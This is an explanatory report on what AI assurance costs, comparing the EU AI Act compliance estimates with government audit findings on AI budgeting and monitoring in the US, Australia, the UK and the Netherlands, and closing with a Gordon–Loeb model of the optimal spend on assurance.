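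The total is 17% of €170,000, the assumed cost of developing an average system. The study based that cost on the midpoint between $100,000 and $300,000, a range from the websites of companies that sell software and marketing services. It treats the exact figure as unimportant because the aim was to estimate a percentage. A system that costs twice as much to develop counts as two units, so its compliance cost also doubles.

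| Requirement | Study's estimate | Kind of work | What the Commission did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Partly assurance: data checks and testing | Counted it |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Mostly paperwork | Counted it |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Mostly paperwork | Counted it |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Assurance | Assigned it to the system's user |
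| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Assurance | Left it out as normal business practice |
| Total | €29,277 | | €10,780 remains |

The Commission then reduced the remaining €10,780 by about a third to exclude work that companies would do without the law, and arrived at €6,000–7,000. It describes this as 4–5% of the development cost, but it works out to 3.5–4.1%.

About three-quarters of the costs the Commission counted are for paperwork, whereas most of the study's total is for assurance. An owner who budgeted for assurance using the Commission's percentage would therefore leave out most of the testing and all of the human review.

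Some of the study's inputs look low. It assumes a wage of €32 an hour, but experts at its workshops objected that AI specialists earn more, and doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000. The authors budget €5,000 for security testing, but 30 hours of red-teaming at their own rate of €200 an hour would cost €6,000, and they price a penetration test at another €5,000–10,000. They exclude external legal advice because its cost varies so much between companies.

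Human oversight is the hardest item to price with a single figure. The Commission expects it to take about a tenth of a full-time post, or 195 hours a year, at an annual cost of €5,000–8,000. The claims agency would then have seven seconds for each of its 100,000 claims. That much time might suit a system that makes a few hundred decisions a year.

The two documents also differ on how often a company pays. Renda and colleagues call €29,277 an annual cost, but their totals for the whole economy count it only once for each new system. A table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists the €6,000–7,000 as a one-off cost and human oversight as a recurring one. In a lifecycle estimate covering five years at a 5% discount rate, the fifth of a post alone would cost about €55,400, nearly twice the study's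 figure for the entire system.

### Certification and quality management

A company must also show that its system meets the requirements, through a conformity assessment. Under the 2021 proposal, most providers of high-risk systems could do this themselves. Others, including makers of some products with AI safety components, would need a notified body to do it, which is an organisation that governments authorise to certify products.

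Renda and colleagues estimate that certifying one system would cost €16,800–23,000. The higher figure includes €4,800 for the company to write its documentation. The other €18,200 pays the notified body for 16 hours of reviewing documents, 19 hours of testing and 14 hours of auditing data and records. The Commission estimates only €3,000–7,500 because it prices a different procedure, in which the notified body audits the company's quality management and reviews each system's documents but doesn't test the system. Even €23,000 is less than a tenth of the estimated price of the cheapest voluntary audit of a frontier developer.

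The higher figure may describe a service that few companies could buy. Experts told Renda and colleagues that notified bodies rarely, if ever, certify individual software products under the EU's medical device rules. These bodies lack the expertise, cannot test software exhaustively, and fear legal consequences if they miss a fault.

The largest sum in the study is for a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and corrects its products. A company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000–330,050 to create one and take one AI product through assessment. Maintenance would then cost €71,400 a year, with €62,400 for one full-time employee and €9,000 for an outside audit. A company that only had to upgrade an existing system would initially pay €117,750–174,800.

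These figures come mostly from one expert on medical software at Philips. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered them the most realistic estimates, but that is a small group. A company outside medicine might also need simpler procedures.

The Commission left the cost of creating a quality management system out of its headline estimate, reasoning that companies whose products need outside certification already have one. This is plausible for a manufacturer of lifts or medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software. The start-up would not need outside certification, but the proposed Act required every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system.

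### €31 billion or €1 billion?

In 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. The study team's reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), says he probably multiplied the study's 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment. That forecast totals €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17% of it is €31 billion, which supports this explanation.

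Adding up the study's yearly figures for the same five years shows how much each assumption matters:

| Systems covered | Work firms would do anyway | Market forecast | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Included | High | €31.3 billion |
| All | Deducted | High | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | Included | High | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Deducted | High | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Deducted | Low | €1.0 billion |

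The total cost depends most on the share of systems that count as high-risk. That share changes the total tenfold, while deducting work that firms would do anyway reduces it by only about a quarter. Tech Monitor quotes a Commission official who objected to Mueller's figure because the main duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Mueller also argued that about 35% of the economy, by value, is in high-risk sectors such as education, health and finance. That share would bring the total to about €11 billion. But as CEPS points out, the Act covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, a tool that grades students or decides who gets a place is high-risk, but a timetabling program would not be.

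Mueller's €31 billion is therefore far too high for the cost of the proposal, but the 10% share is also an assumption. When the Commission estimated 5–15%, legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. CEPS accepts that other researchers could reasonably challenge its choice.

Mueller's other figure, up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm, has a better basis. It matches the top of the study's range for setting up a quality management system plus the first year's maintenance, a total of €401,450. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff call it "misleading" to include this cost because most companies making AI systems already have such procedures. The sum is a fair upper estimate for a 100-person firm that has none of these procedures, but a poor estimate of what a typical firm would pay.

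### What would firms have done anyway?

The cost of a law is what companies spend on the required work minus what they would have spent on it anyway. Suppose a law requires €15,000 of testing and €15,000 of record-keeping for a recruitment tool. Firm A already does the testing, so the law adds only the €15,000 for record-keeping. Firm B does neither, so the law adds €30,000. If 100 such tools are on the market, the law costs €1.5 million if every firm resembles A and €3 million if every firm resembles B.

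Both firms still need €30,000 in their budgets. If a manager at Firm A read that compliance costs €15,000 per system and budgeted only that amount, there would be no money for the testing. The baseline can also change. Firm A might have cut its testing in a bad year if the law had allowed it, in which case the law causes more of the spending than the calculation shows.

Renda and colleagues had no survey of how much testing companies already did, so they ranked industries by how intensively they use data. They assumed that information technology, the most data-intensive industry, would save 50% of the compliance cost. Transport would save about 6%. The ranking is a weak substitute for evidence, because a company can handle a lot of data without checking whether its AI system treats people fairly.

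The resulting discount averages 9% at the start and rises to 36% by 2025, mainly because the authors assumed other industries would catch up as they learned the new rules. Learning lowers the cost of obeying a law, but it isn't work a company would have done without the law. With the 36% discount, the cost per system falls to €18,629, still more than twice the Commission's figure.

### Why small firms pay more for their size

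Renda and colleagues treat about half of the cost of creating a quality management system as fixed and the rest as proportional to the number of staff. They treat the yearly maintenance as entirely fixed. The table applies their formula to the first year of a firm that has no quality management system and one AI product:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
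| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The smallest firm pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest. The Commission puts the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized firm (roughly its sales minus what it buys from others) at €174,000. A ten-person firm of average output could not cover even the lowest estimate with one year's value added. It would have to borrow, raise money from investors, share a system with other firms or stay out of the high-risk market.

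The compliance cost per system also falls more heavily on small firms, because they often have fewer customers. To cover a cost of €29,277, a company with 1,000 customers needs about €29 from each, while one with ten customers needs about €2,928 from each.

The study probably understates this problem because it makes compliance costs proportional to a system's price. A €17,000 tool counts as a tenth of a unit, so the study assumes its maker needs about 34 hours to meet all five requirements. Reading the rules and documenting the tool would not take a tenth as long just because it was cheap to build.

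The Commission replied that most small firms would not be affected because they make no high-risk systems. It added that large firms often build systems for a single customer, and in those cases cannot spread the costs either. It proposed free advice and test facilities for small firms but acknowledged that these would not fully offset the costs.

### The delay and the savings claimed in 2026

The main high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. As of December 2026, a company with a stand-alone system has another year to prepare.

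The 16-month delay saves about €17,000 for a system already in use, because the company can put off paying for the one-fifth of a full-time post that the study assumed. A company that has already hired someone saves nothing unless it can give that person other work.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrow the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts. This should reduce the number of systems classified as high-risk. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown that category.

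Machinery moves out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Manufacturers may avoid some duplicate paperwork, but they will still have to do most of the testing.

When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, Eunews (2025) reported expected savings of at least €225 million a year from the relief for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 estimates, which put the entire cost of complying with the high-risk rules at €100–500 million in 2025. At the study's €4,390 per system, €225 million would pay for all the documentation and records of about 51,000 systems, but the study's high forecast implies only about 39,000 high-risk systems in 2025, from companies of every size.

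The savings look more plausible if they include quality management. The same €225 million would cover a year of maintaining quality management systems at about 3,150 firms. But the Commission would then be claiming savings on a cost it mostly left out of its estimate of the law's burden.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives a larger savings estimate of €5 billion by 2029. This covers the whole package of digital reforms, including changes to data protection and cybersecurity reporting, so it is of little use for estimating savings on AI alone. The Delors Centre, a research institute, criticises the package's savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and argues that some amendments could increase legal uncertainty. If so, companies might spend part of their savings on documentation on legal advice.

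The amending regulation describes the compliance burden so far as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It gives no figure for the burden. A company that prepares without standards may have to redo its tests once they are published, and neither of the 2021 documents includes that cost.

The high-risk rules have not begun to apply, so companies cannot yet have records of a full year under them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) schedules an evaluation of the Act for 2029, by which time providers of stand-alone systems will have had at least a year of experience with the rules. The evaluation could replace the study's assumed hours with recorded ones if companies log testing and paperwork separately and note which work they were already doing.

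## What have government auditors found about AI budgets?

The EU's cost estimates are based on assumed hours of work, but government auditors can examine what public bodies have planned, spent and done. An audit of AI spending could reach three conclusions that are easy to confuse.

Take the claims agency. Its first year of testing would cost $28,380, and having a supervisor re-examine 2% of claims would cost another $30,000, a total of $58,380. An auditor might find that:

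- costs were unknown, because the agency never worked out this total;
- monitoring was missing, because supervisors did not re-examine the claims;
- the budget fell short, because the agency set aside only $40,000, which is $18,380 too little.

Each can be true without the others. Supervisors might check every claim in the sample without recording their hours, which would leave the cost of monitoring unknown. Or the agency might set aside the full $58,380 but hire no one to do the work. To prove that a budget fell short, an auditor needs to know both how much the necessary work costs and how much money was set aside for it.

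### GAO's study of 13 purchases

The most detailed evidence on costs comes from GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchases. It covers four purchases at the Department of Defense (DOD), four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It interviewed the officials who ran the purchases, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce, which had no purchases in the review.

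GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so its findings can't be generalised to the rest of the government. At DOD, it picked four from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

Officials at all five agencies told GAO that AI costs were hard to understand. Their agreement partly reflects GAO's method. GAO first selected the problems that officials at most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then confirmed that each area was a problem at all five. The interviews don't show how often the difficulty led to a wrong budget.

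The largest sum in the review comes from the Army's XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with a very small crew and AI to help it aim. Vendors proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. Five years of fees for one vehicle would have a present value of about $1.3 million at a 5% discount rate. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper kind of licence. The fee was an asking price for the use of software, so it does not show what testing or monitoring would cost.

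Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs later. They said budgeting is difficult because programme staff are used to buying hardware and struggle to predict how the cost of cloud services and computing will change. They also said that the traditional plan of five years of development followed by operations and maintenance doesn't fit AI. A model that needs regular retraining and retesting has no clear end to its development, so a budget that drops sharply after year five could leave this work without funding.

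GAO warns that agencies may find some systems too expensive to sustain. But it doesn't compare budgeted and actual costs for any of the 13 purchases, so readers can't tell whether this has already happened.

DOD first funded Maven, a military image-analysis programme, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Maven's officials have since studied the cost of AI purchases over time and used what they learned to build a comprehensive estimate that includes sustainment, the cost of keeping a system working after delivery. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. GAO does not publish the estimate, so outsiders can't check whether Maven's budget covers it.

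GSA tried to control the cost of USAi, its platform that gives federal employees access to chatbots from several companies, by paying for usage instead of buying licences. It expects most employees to use the service lightly. Suppose a licence costs $20 a month and an agency has 10,000 employees. Licences for everyone would cost $2.4 million a year. If only 2,000 employees used the service, and each used $5 worth a month, paying for usage would cost $120,000 a year. But the bill rises with use, so the agency has to forecast demand.

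### Testing after the contract is signed

Officials at all five agencies also had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that there aren't yet well-defined tests for every kind of AI because the services are so varied and complex. Officials at several agencies stressed that testing has to continue during use because a model's performance can decline. GSA repeatedly runs a set of performance tests on the models in USAi, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

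A contract can prevent an agency from getting this testing done. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help write hazard mitigation plans, which describe how a community will reduce the damage from future disasters. FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. This limited the conditions it could add, and officials said they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. With a larger budget, FEMA could perhaps have paid its own staff to test the tool, but the vendor would still have had no duty to run tests or act on the results.

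Agencies also sometimes become responsible for testing AI they did not decide to buy. GSA bought software to track building and equipment maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warns that when vendors add AI this way and the contract has no terms for it, the buyer faces a higher risk of unexpected costs and of drift.

Agencies can also lose what they learn from testing if they don't record it. A second FEMA system assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials found that it struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the feedback, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months. If five other FEMA teams had each spent 40 hours rediscovering the fault, it would have cost FEMA $12,000 at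 the $60 an hour assumed for the claims agency's staff. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both this system and the planning tool.

VA also recorded no lessons when it retired its tool for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

None of the four agencies required officials to record such lessons. GAO recommended that each agency require it, and all four agreed. GAO lists the four recommendations as open, which means it has not yet confirmed any action.

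### What M-25-22 asks for

The US government already has guidance on most of these problems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced an earlier one and asks agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. GAO sorts its main requests by stage:

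| Stage | What agencies should do | Why it matters for assurance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Form a team that includes budget, data, security and legal experts; research the market; ask bidders for transparent prices and for data and models that can move to another vendor | The agency can compare running costs and prepare for a change of vendor |
| At the award | Agree terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on the vendor; preferably test the product first | The agency can secure the rights it needs for later tests |
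| After the award | Authorise the system before use; oversee its performance; settle rights and data when the contract ends | Staff need time for this throughout the system's life |

Under the memorandum, an agency that runs an independent evaluation should also keep the test data from the vendor and make sure the data resembles what the system will handle in use. The claims agency would take its 200 test cases from real claims and keep them secret from the model vendor. Agencies should also evaluate a system's value throughout its life, considering operation and maintenance costs and how well it works compared with the alternatives.

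M-25-22 deals with unknown costs and missing monitoring. The actions GAO lists do not include setting aside a particular sum for monitoring, so an agency could take them all and still budget too little for it.

It is too early to tell whether the memorandum works. The agencies signed all 44 contracts and agreements before OMB issued it. They had until 29 December 2025 to make their policies comply with it, but GAO reviewed the policies in force that September.

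### Systems that nobody has counted

An organisation has to know which AI systems it has before it can budget for monitoring them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO examined the lists of AI uses that US civilian agencies have to keep. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two of the lists included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

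Some agencies did not report what stage their systems had reached, which makes a big difference to a monitoring budget. If monitoring one system cost $30,000 a year, monitoring the 200 systems in operation would cost $6 million a year. Someone who assumed all 1,200 were in operation would budget $36 million.

France has a similar problem. Three government inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), report that the state's central digital office has an incomplete count of more than 140 AI products. The number of projects per ministry ranges from zero to 74. The inspectorates also warn that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI tools without official oversight. Nobody can monitor these uses or work out their cost until managers know about them.

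Even a single organisation can lose track of the AI it uses. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) studied the country's tax office in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The tax office gave the auditors a list of 43 models it had built and was using in May 2024. In September, it said its only other AI was approved public tools, its website assistant and some uses in call centres. The next month, it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents. It had retired the original models for that work, but in January 2025 it told ANAO that it was using commercial software with AI for a similar purpose.

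The list of 43 models also left out each model's purpose, performance and ongoing cost. The tax office says running costs are one reason it might retire a model, so individual teams may know their own costs. Without those costs in one place, senior managers can't add them up or see which models cost the most to maintain.

### Was anyone monitoring the systems?

ANAO has the clearest evidence of missing monitoring because it examined the records of individual models. It looked at all 14 models that the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024 and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of them. The tax office had developed technical performance measures for only one, and said they were hard to develop for ten of the others, which look for patterns in data without labelled examples.

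That explanation doesn't cover other kinds of monitoring. The tax office could have tracked whether the models saved staff time or increased the tax collected, but it provided no evidence that it had done so for any of the 14. It also didn't regularly check them for reliability or fairness. For one model, staff had drafted a document setting out when falling performance should trigger retraining, but nobody had approved it. All 14 models had been in use for less than a year, which may excuse the lack of a full evaluation but not of routine checks.

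The tax office did monitor an older group of models, which select claims for work-related expenses that look wrong. Officers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of the cases closed under one model and 99.60% under another. The regular reports didn't compare these rates with results from before the models were introduced, so the rates don't show how much the models helped. They also leave out incorrect claims that the models didn't select.

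The audit cost ANAO about A$893,000, a rare published price for an outside audit of a public body's AI. It reviewed the tax office's policies, records and selected models. ANAO was still developing the skills to test in depth how AI tools work, so a full technical audit could cost more.

The UK and Dutch auditors covered many more organisations in less depth. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) surveyed 87 government bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Only 30% had risk and quality assurance processes that explicitly covered AI, and another 46% planned to introduce them.

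Most of the 87 bodies had no AI in use, so the 70% without processes for AI risks were not all running AI without checks. Thirty-two bodies had put AI into use and about 26 had such processes, so at least six were using AI without them. The true number is probably higher, since some of the 26 may have written their rules before using any AI. Some bodies may also fail to follow their written processes, which a survey of this kind would not reveal.

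In the Netherlands, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the national auditor for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Of these, 120 were in use, and the organisations did not know whether 42 of them (35%) were meeting expectations. In some cases, they had never set goals for the system. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), adds that organisations had assessed the risks of only 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial. They had not assessed the risks of 81 and did not know whether they had done so for the other 74.

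These answers suggest that monitoring was often weak, but they are less direct evidence than ANAO's. An organisation might check every day that a system is running and still not know how well it performs. The Dutch auditor also did not verify what the organisations reported. The organisations had some reason to play down risks, because systems in the AI Act's lower risk classes face fewer requirements.

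### Did the money fall short?

None of these audits compares the cost of the monitoring an organisation needed with the money it had budgeted for it, but several contain signs that money or staff were scarce.

The strongest sign of a funding shortfall comes from the Australian tax office, which was building a central system to monitor its models. In June 2024, it reported that "funding pressures" and a shortage of staff with the right skills were affecting the project. A month earlier, one of its senior committees had recommended continuing the work with existing funding and staff. The tax office planned to finish the system in December 2026, up to 41 months after it put the first of the 14 models into use. In the meantime, it told staff in May 2024 to check performance regularly and review models every six months. The Australian National Audit Office doesn't report how much the central system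 needed or received, so the size of any shortfall is unknown.

The Dutch government auditor interviewed 11 organisations about their difficulties with AI. The obstacles included limited budgets and too few staff, but these affected the development and use of AI in general, not monitoring specifically. One organisation complained that developers spent a lot of time accounting for their work instead of building systems. More money for assurance might relieve that problem if it paid for specialist staff rather than more paperwork.

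The Dutch organisations had also ended 141 systems, although 82 of them had performed as expected or better. One reason was a lack of capacity to develop them further. Ending these systems doesn't necessarily show poor budgeting, because 121 were experiments. An organisation may reasonably stop a successful experiment if the finished system would cost more to run and check than it is worth.

The UK government's Central Digital and Data Office estimated that almost a third of civil service tasks could be automated, but did not assess whether this was feasible or how much it would cost. A savings forecast based on this estimate would therefore leave out the cost of building the systems and checking their work. The government's draft strategy for AI in the public sector also had no funding plan.

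The NAO gives one estimate of need. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that provides technical expertise, thought it would need £101 million over five years, before inflation. That estimate covers all of the team's work, so it can't be used to measure a shortfall in assurance funding.

The table shows which of the three conclusions, if any, each of the main audits supports:

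| Audit | Costs unknown | Monitoring missing | Budget too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchases, 2026 | Yes, according to officials at five agencies | In some cases, such as FEMA's planning tool | Not shown |
| US lists of AI uses, 2023 | Indirectly, because the lists were incomplete | Not shown | Not shown |
| UK survey, 2024 | Yes, for the planned automation | Most bodies had no assurance process covering AI | Not shown |
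| Dutch survey, 2024 | Not shown | Probably, for some of the 42 systems with unknown results | Not shown, though organisations mentioned limited budgets |
| Australian Taxation Office, 2025 | Partly, because the central list left out costs | Yes, for all 14 recent models | Not shown, though one project reported funding pressures |

The last column doesn't show that the budgets were large enough, because an auditor can't measure a shortfall until somebody has estimated the cost of the work. The Australian tax office could start by estimating how many hours of monitoring each model needs a year. At an assumed 100 hours per model and A$100 an hour, monitoring all 43 models would cost A$430,000 a year, and ANAO could compare that figure with the tax office's budget.

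## Do organisations budget too little for assurance, and why?

Government auditors have not yet measured a shortfall in an assurance budget, partly because "too little" can mean three things. An organisation may budget less than it ends up spending, spend less than the amount that would minimise its own costs, or spend less than would be best when everyone's losses are counted.

| Meaning | Example for the claims agency | Data that would establish it |
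|---|---|---|
| Budget is below actual spending | It sets aside $40,000 and spends $58,380 | Planned and actual amounts for the same assurance tasks |
| Spending is below what minimises the agency's own costs | Another $20,000 of checking would save it $50,000 in expected losses | How far its losses fall with each extra dollar of checking |
| Spending is below what is best for everyone | Another $20,000 would save the agency $5,000 and claimants $60,000 | The same measurement, plus the losses of people outside the agency |

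Comparing an organisation's spending on assurance with its budget does not show whether the budget was large enough. If an agency plans no monitoring and does none, its spending matches its plan, however much harm follows. An agency that pays twice the planned price for a useless monitor has gone over budget, but it has also spent too much.

### Budgets and actual spending

Research on ordinary IT projects gives the best evidence on overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. On average, a project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median was 1.0, and projects cost less than planned about as often as they cost more.

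The average is so much higher than the median because a few projects cost many times their estimate. If ten projects are each budgeted at $1 million, and nine cost exactly that while one costs $9 million, the average ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.8 and the median is 1.0. The worst case in the data was a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law. The chance that such a project costs more than x times its estimate is (x/2)^−1.3, so about one in eight would cost more than ten times their estimate. Actual projects beyond that point were even more extreme than the formula predicts. In such a distribution, the standard deviation never settles on a stable value, so a finance department can't use it to set a safe reserve.

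Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that large overruns spread through a system because a problem in one component causes problems in others that depend on it. Their computer simulation produced the same pattern.

The study probably understates overruns, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data, and it omits abandoned projects. More importantly for assurance, its costs exclude maintenance and operation, so a project could finish on budget and leave no money for monitoring, human review or revalidation.

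Surveys of AI spending do include running costs, but every sponsor sells something related to the problem. The consulting firm McKinsey gives its results in *The cost of intelligence*, and MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement* adds the sample size. Mavvrik, which sells software for managing AI costs, published *2025 State of AI Cost Governance* (2025) and announced the next year's results in *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026). The trade news site CFO Dive reported a survey by WitnessAI, an AI security company. The other sponsors are DataRobot (2025), which sells software for building and running AI, and Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice.

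| Survey | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | 75 respondents | 93% exceeded their AI budgets |
| Mavvrik, 2026 | 396 organisations | 89% missed AI cost forecasts by more than 10% |
| Mavvrik, 2025 | 372 companies | 85% missed AI cost forecasts by more than 10% |
| WitnessAI, reported by CFO Dive | 300 US executives | 68% had at least some AI projects over budget in the past year |
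| DataRobot, 2025 | Hundreds of decision-makers | Nearly all underestimated the lifecycle cost of AI |
| Gartner, 2026 | 1,303 respondents | About 11% did not know what their function spent on AI in 2025 |

None of these figures covers assurance alone. DataRobot's survey comes closest, because it lists correcting hallucinations (statements a model has made up) among the top unexpected costs of AI agents. By the quality-cost definitions, however, that is mostly a cost of failure rather than of checking. In Mavvrik's 2026 survey, companies most often blamed data platforms for unexpected spending, and CFO Dive reports that 43% named tokens as a top source.

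AI budgets can also overrun for reasons unrelated to assurance. McKinsey notes that token use can vary by a factor of up to 30 for the same task. If the agency's examiners used the assistant twice as much as expected, its AI bill would exceed the budget even if it had budgeted correctly for testing. Mavvrik's figures also include forecasts that were too high, so some of the 89% may have spent less than they planned.

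The share of companies whose forecasts were accurate to within 10% fell from 15% in 2025 to 11% in 2026, but with samples of this size, the drop could be due to chance.

Together, the surveys are reasonable evidence that companies forecast AI spending badly, but they don't show whether companies forecast assurance better or worse than other AI costs. Researchers could find out by asking companies for their planned and actual hours of testing, monitoring and review.

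Overruns elsewhere may still reduce the money for assurance. If the agency's vendor fees ran $30,000 over a fixed budget, it could more easily postpone its monthly review of claims than refuse to pay the vendor. Mavvrik reports that unexpected AI costs led to emergency spending freezes at a third of organisations, although CFO Dive's account suggests the figure is a third of the 62% whose decisions those costs had affected, or about one in five of all organisations. Mavvrik does not break down what companies cut.

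### How much is assurance worth?

To judge whether spending is too low, an organisation has to compare it with the best amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how to find that amount for computer security. In their model, an organisation chooses z, the number of dollars it spends on protection, to make this net benefit as large as possible:

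Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and S(z, v) is that chance after the organisation has spent z. The expected loss without further spending is therefore v × L. Each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the organisation should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce it by only one dollar.

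Gordon and Loeb examined two families of curves for S. The first is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where higher values of α and β mean that spending works better. Suppose the agency's expected loss from errors is $1 million, β is 1 and α is 1/100,000, so that the first $100,000 of checking halves the loss. Its total cost is:

z + $1,000,000 / (1 + z/100,000)

The total is lowest where (1 + z/100,000)² = 10, which gives z = 100,000 × (√10 − 1), or about $216,000.

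Suppose the same errors also cost claimants and other outsiders $2 million, and that checking reduces their losses at the same rate. Replacing $1 million with $3 million changes the 10 to 30 and raises the best spend for the organisation and outsiders combined to about $448,000.

| Spent on checking | Agency's expected loss | Agency's total cost | Outsiders' expected loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
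| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $216,000 | $316,000 | $532,000 | $632,000 | $1,165,000 |
| $448,000 | $183,000 | $630,000 | $365,000 | $995,000 |
| $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |

An agency that spent $300,000 on assurance would be spending more than is best for its own finances but less than is best for the public. Raising its spending from $216,000 to $448,000 would increase its overall costs by $98,000 but save outsiders $267,000.

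The agency expects to lose $316,000 even when it spends the best amount, so incidents alone don't prove that an organisation spends too little. Gordon and Loeb overlooked this when they introduced their model. They concluded that many firms appeared to invest too little, citing a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected security breaches and average reported losses exceeded $2 million. But under their model, firms that spent the right amount would also have had breaches.

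Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of curves, the best spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. The limit is 25% when β is 1, and the agency's $216,000 is about 22%. These are percentages of the losses included in the calculation, so an organisation that counts only its own losses can't use 37% as a ceiling on the spend that would be best for everyone. In the example, the best spend for everyone is 45% of the agency's own expected loss.

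The 37% limit also assumes that protection has no fixed costs. If the agency had to spend $200,000 setting up its monitoring before any check worked, its best total spend would be $416,000, or 42% of its expected loss. If the set-up cost more than about $468,000, the agency would lose less by not checking at all. The best spend can also exceed 37% if spending reduces losses in a different pattern. For example, if a single $900,000 control removed the whole $1 million loss and nothing cheaper helped, the best spend would be 90%.

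### Can the model be used for AI?

An owner of an AI system rarely knows how quickly spending reduces its losses, and the answer depends heavily on this. With the same expected loss of $1 million, the best spend changes as follows:

| Spending that would halve the loss | Best spend |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | $174,000 |
| $100,000 | $216,000 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $1 million | $0 |

The agency could measure this effect by adding a second check to a random half of its claims and comparing the errors that later come to light. It would also need to know where its losses arise. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, breaks the expected loss from each use into three factors:

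Expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average cost of the harm

If 5% of the agency's 100,000 drafts a year are seriously wrong, examiners miss a tenth of those, and each missed error costs $2,000, the yearly loss is $1 million. To match the example, an extra $100,000 of checking would have to cut missed errors from 500 to 250. Srivastava warns that the formula is not a validated way to forecast losses, and that rare extreme losses and unreported failures can distort it. Some harms, such as a loss of dignity, may have no meaningful price.

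The Gordon–Loeb model also covers a single period, so it leaves out drift and vendor updates, which make earlier checks less useful. It assumes the organisation cares only about the average loss, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. An agency that could not absorb a $10 million incident should spend more than the amount the model gives.

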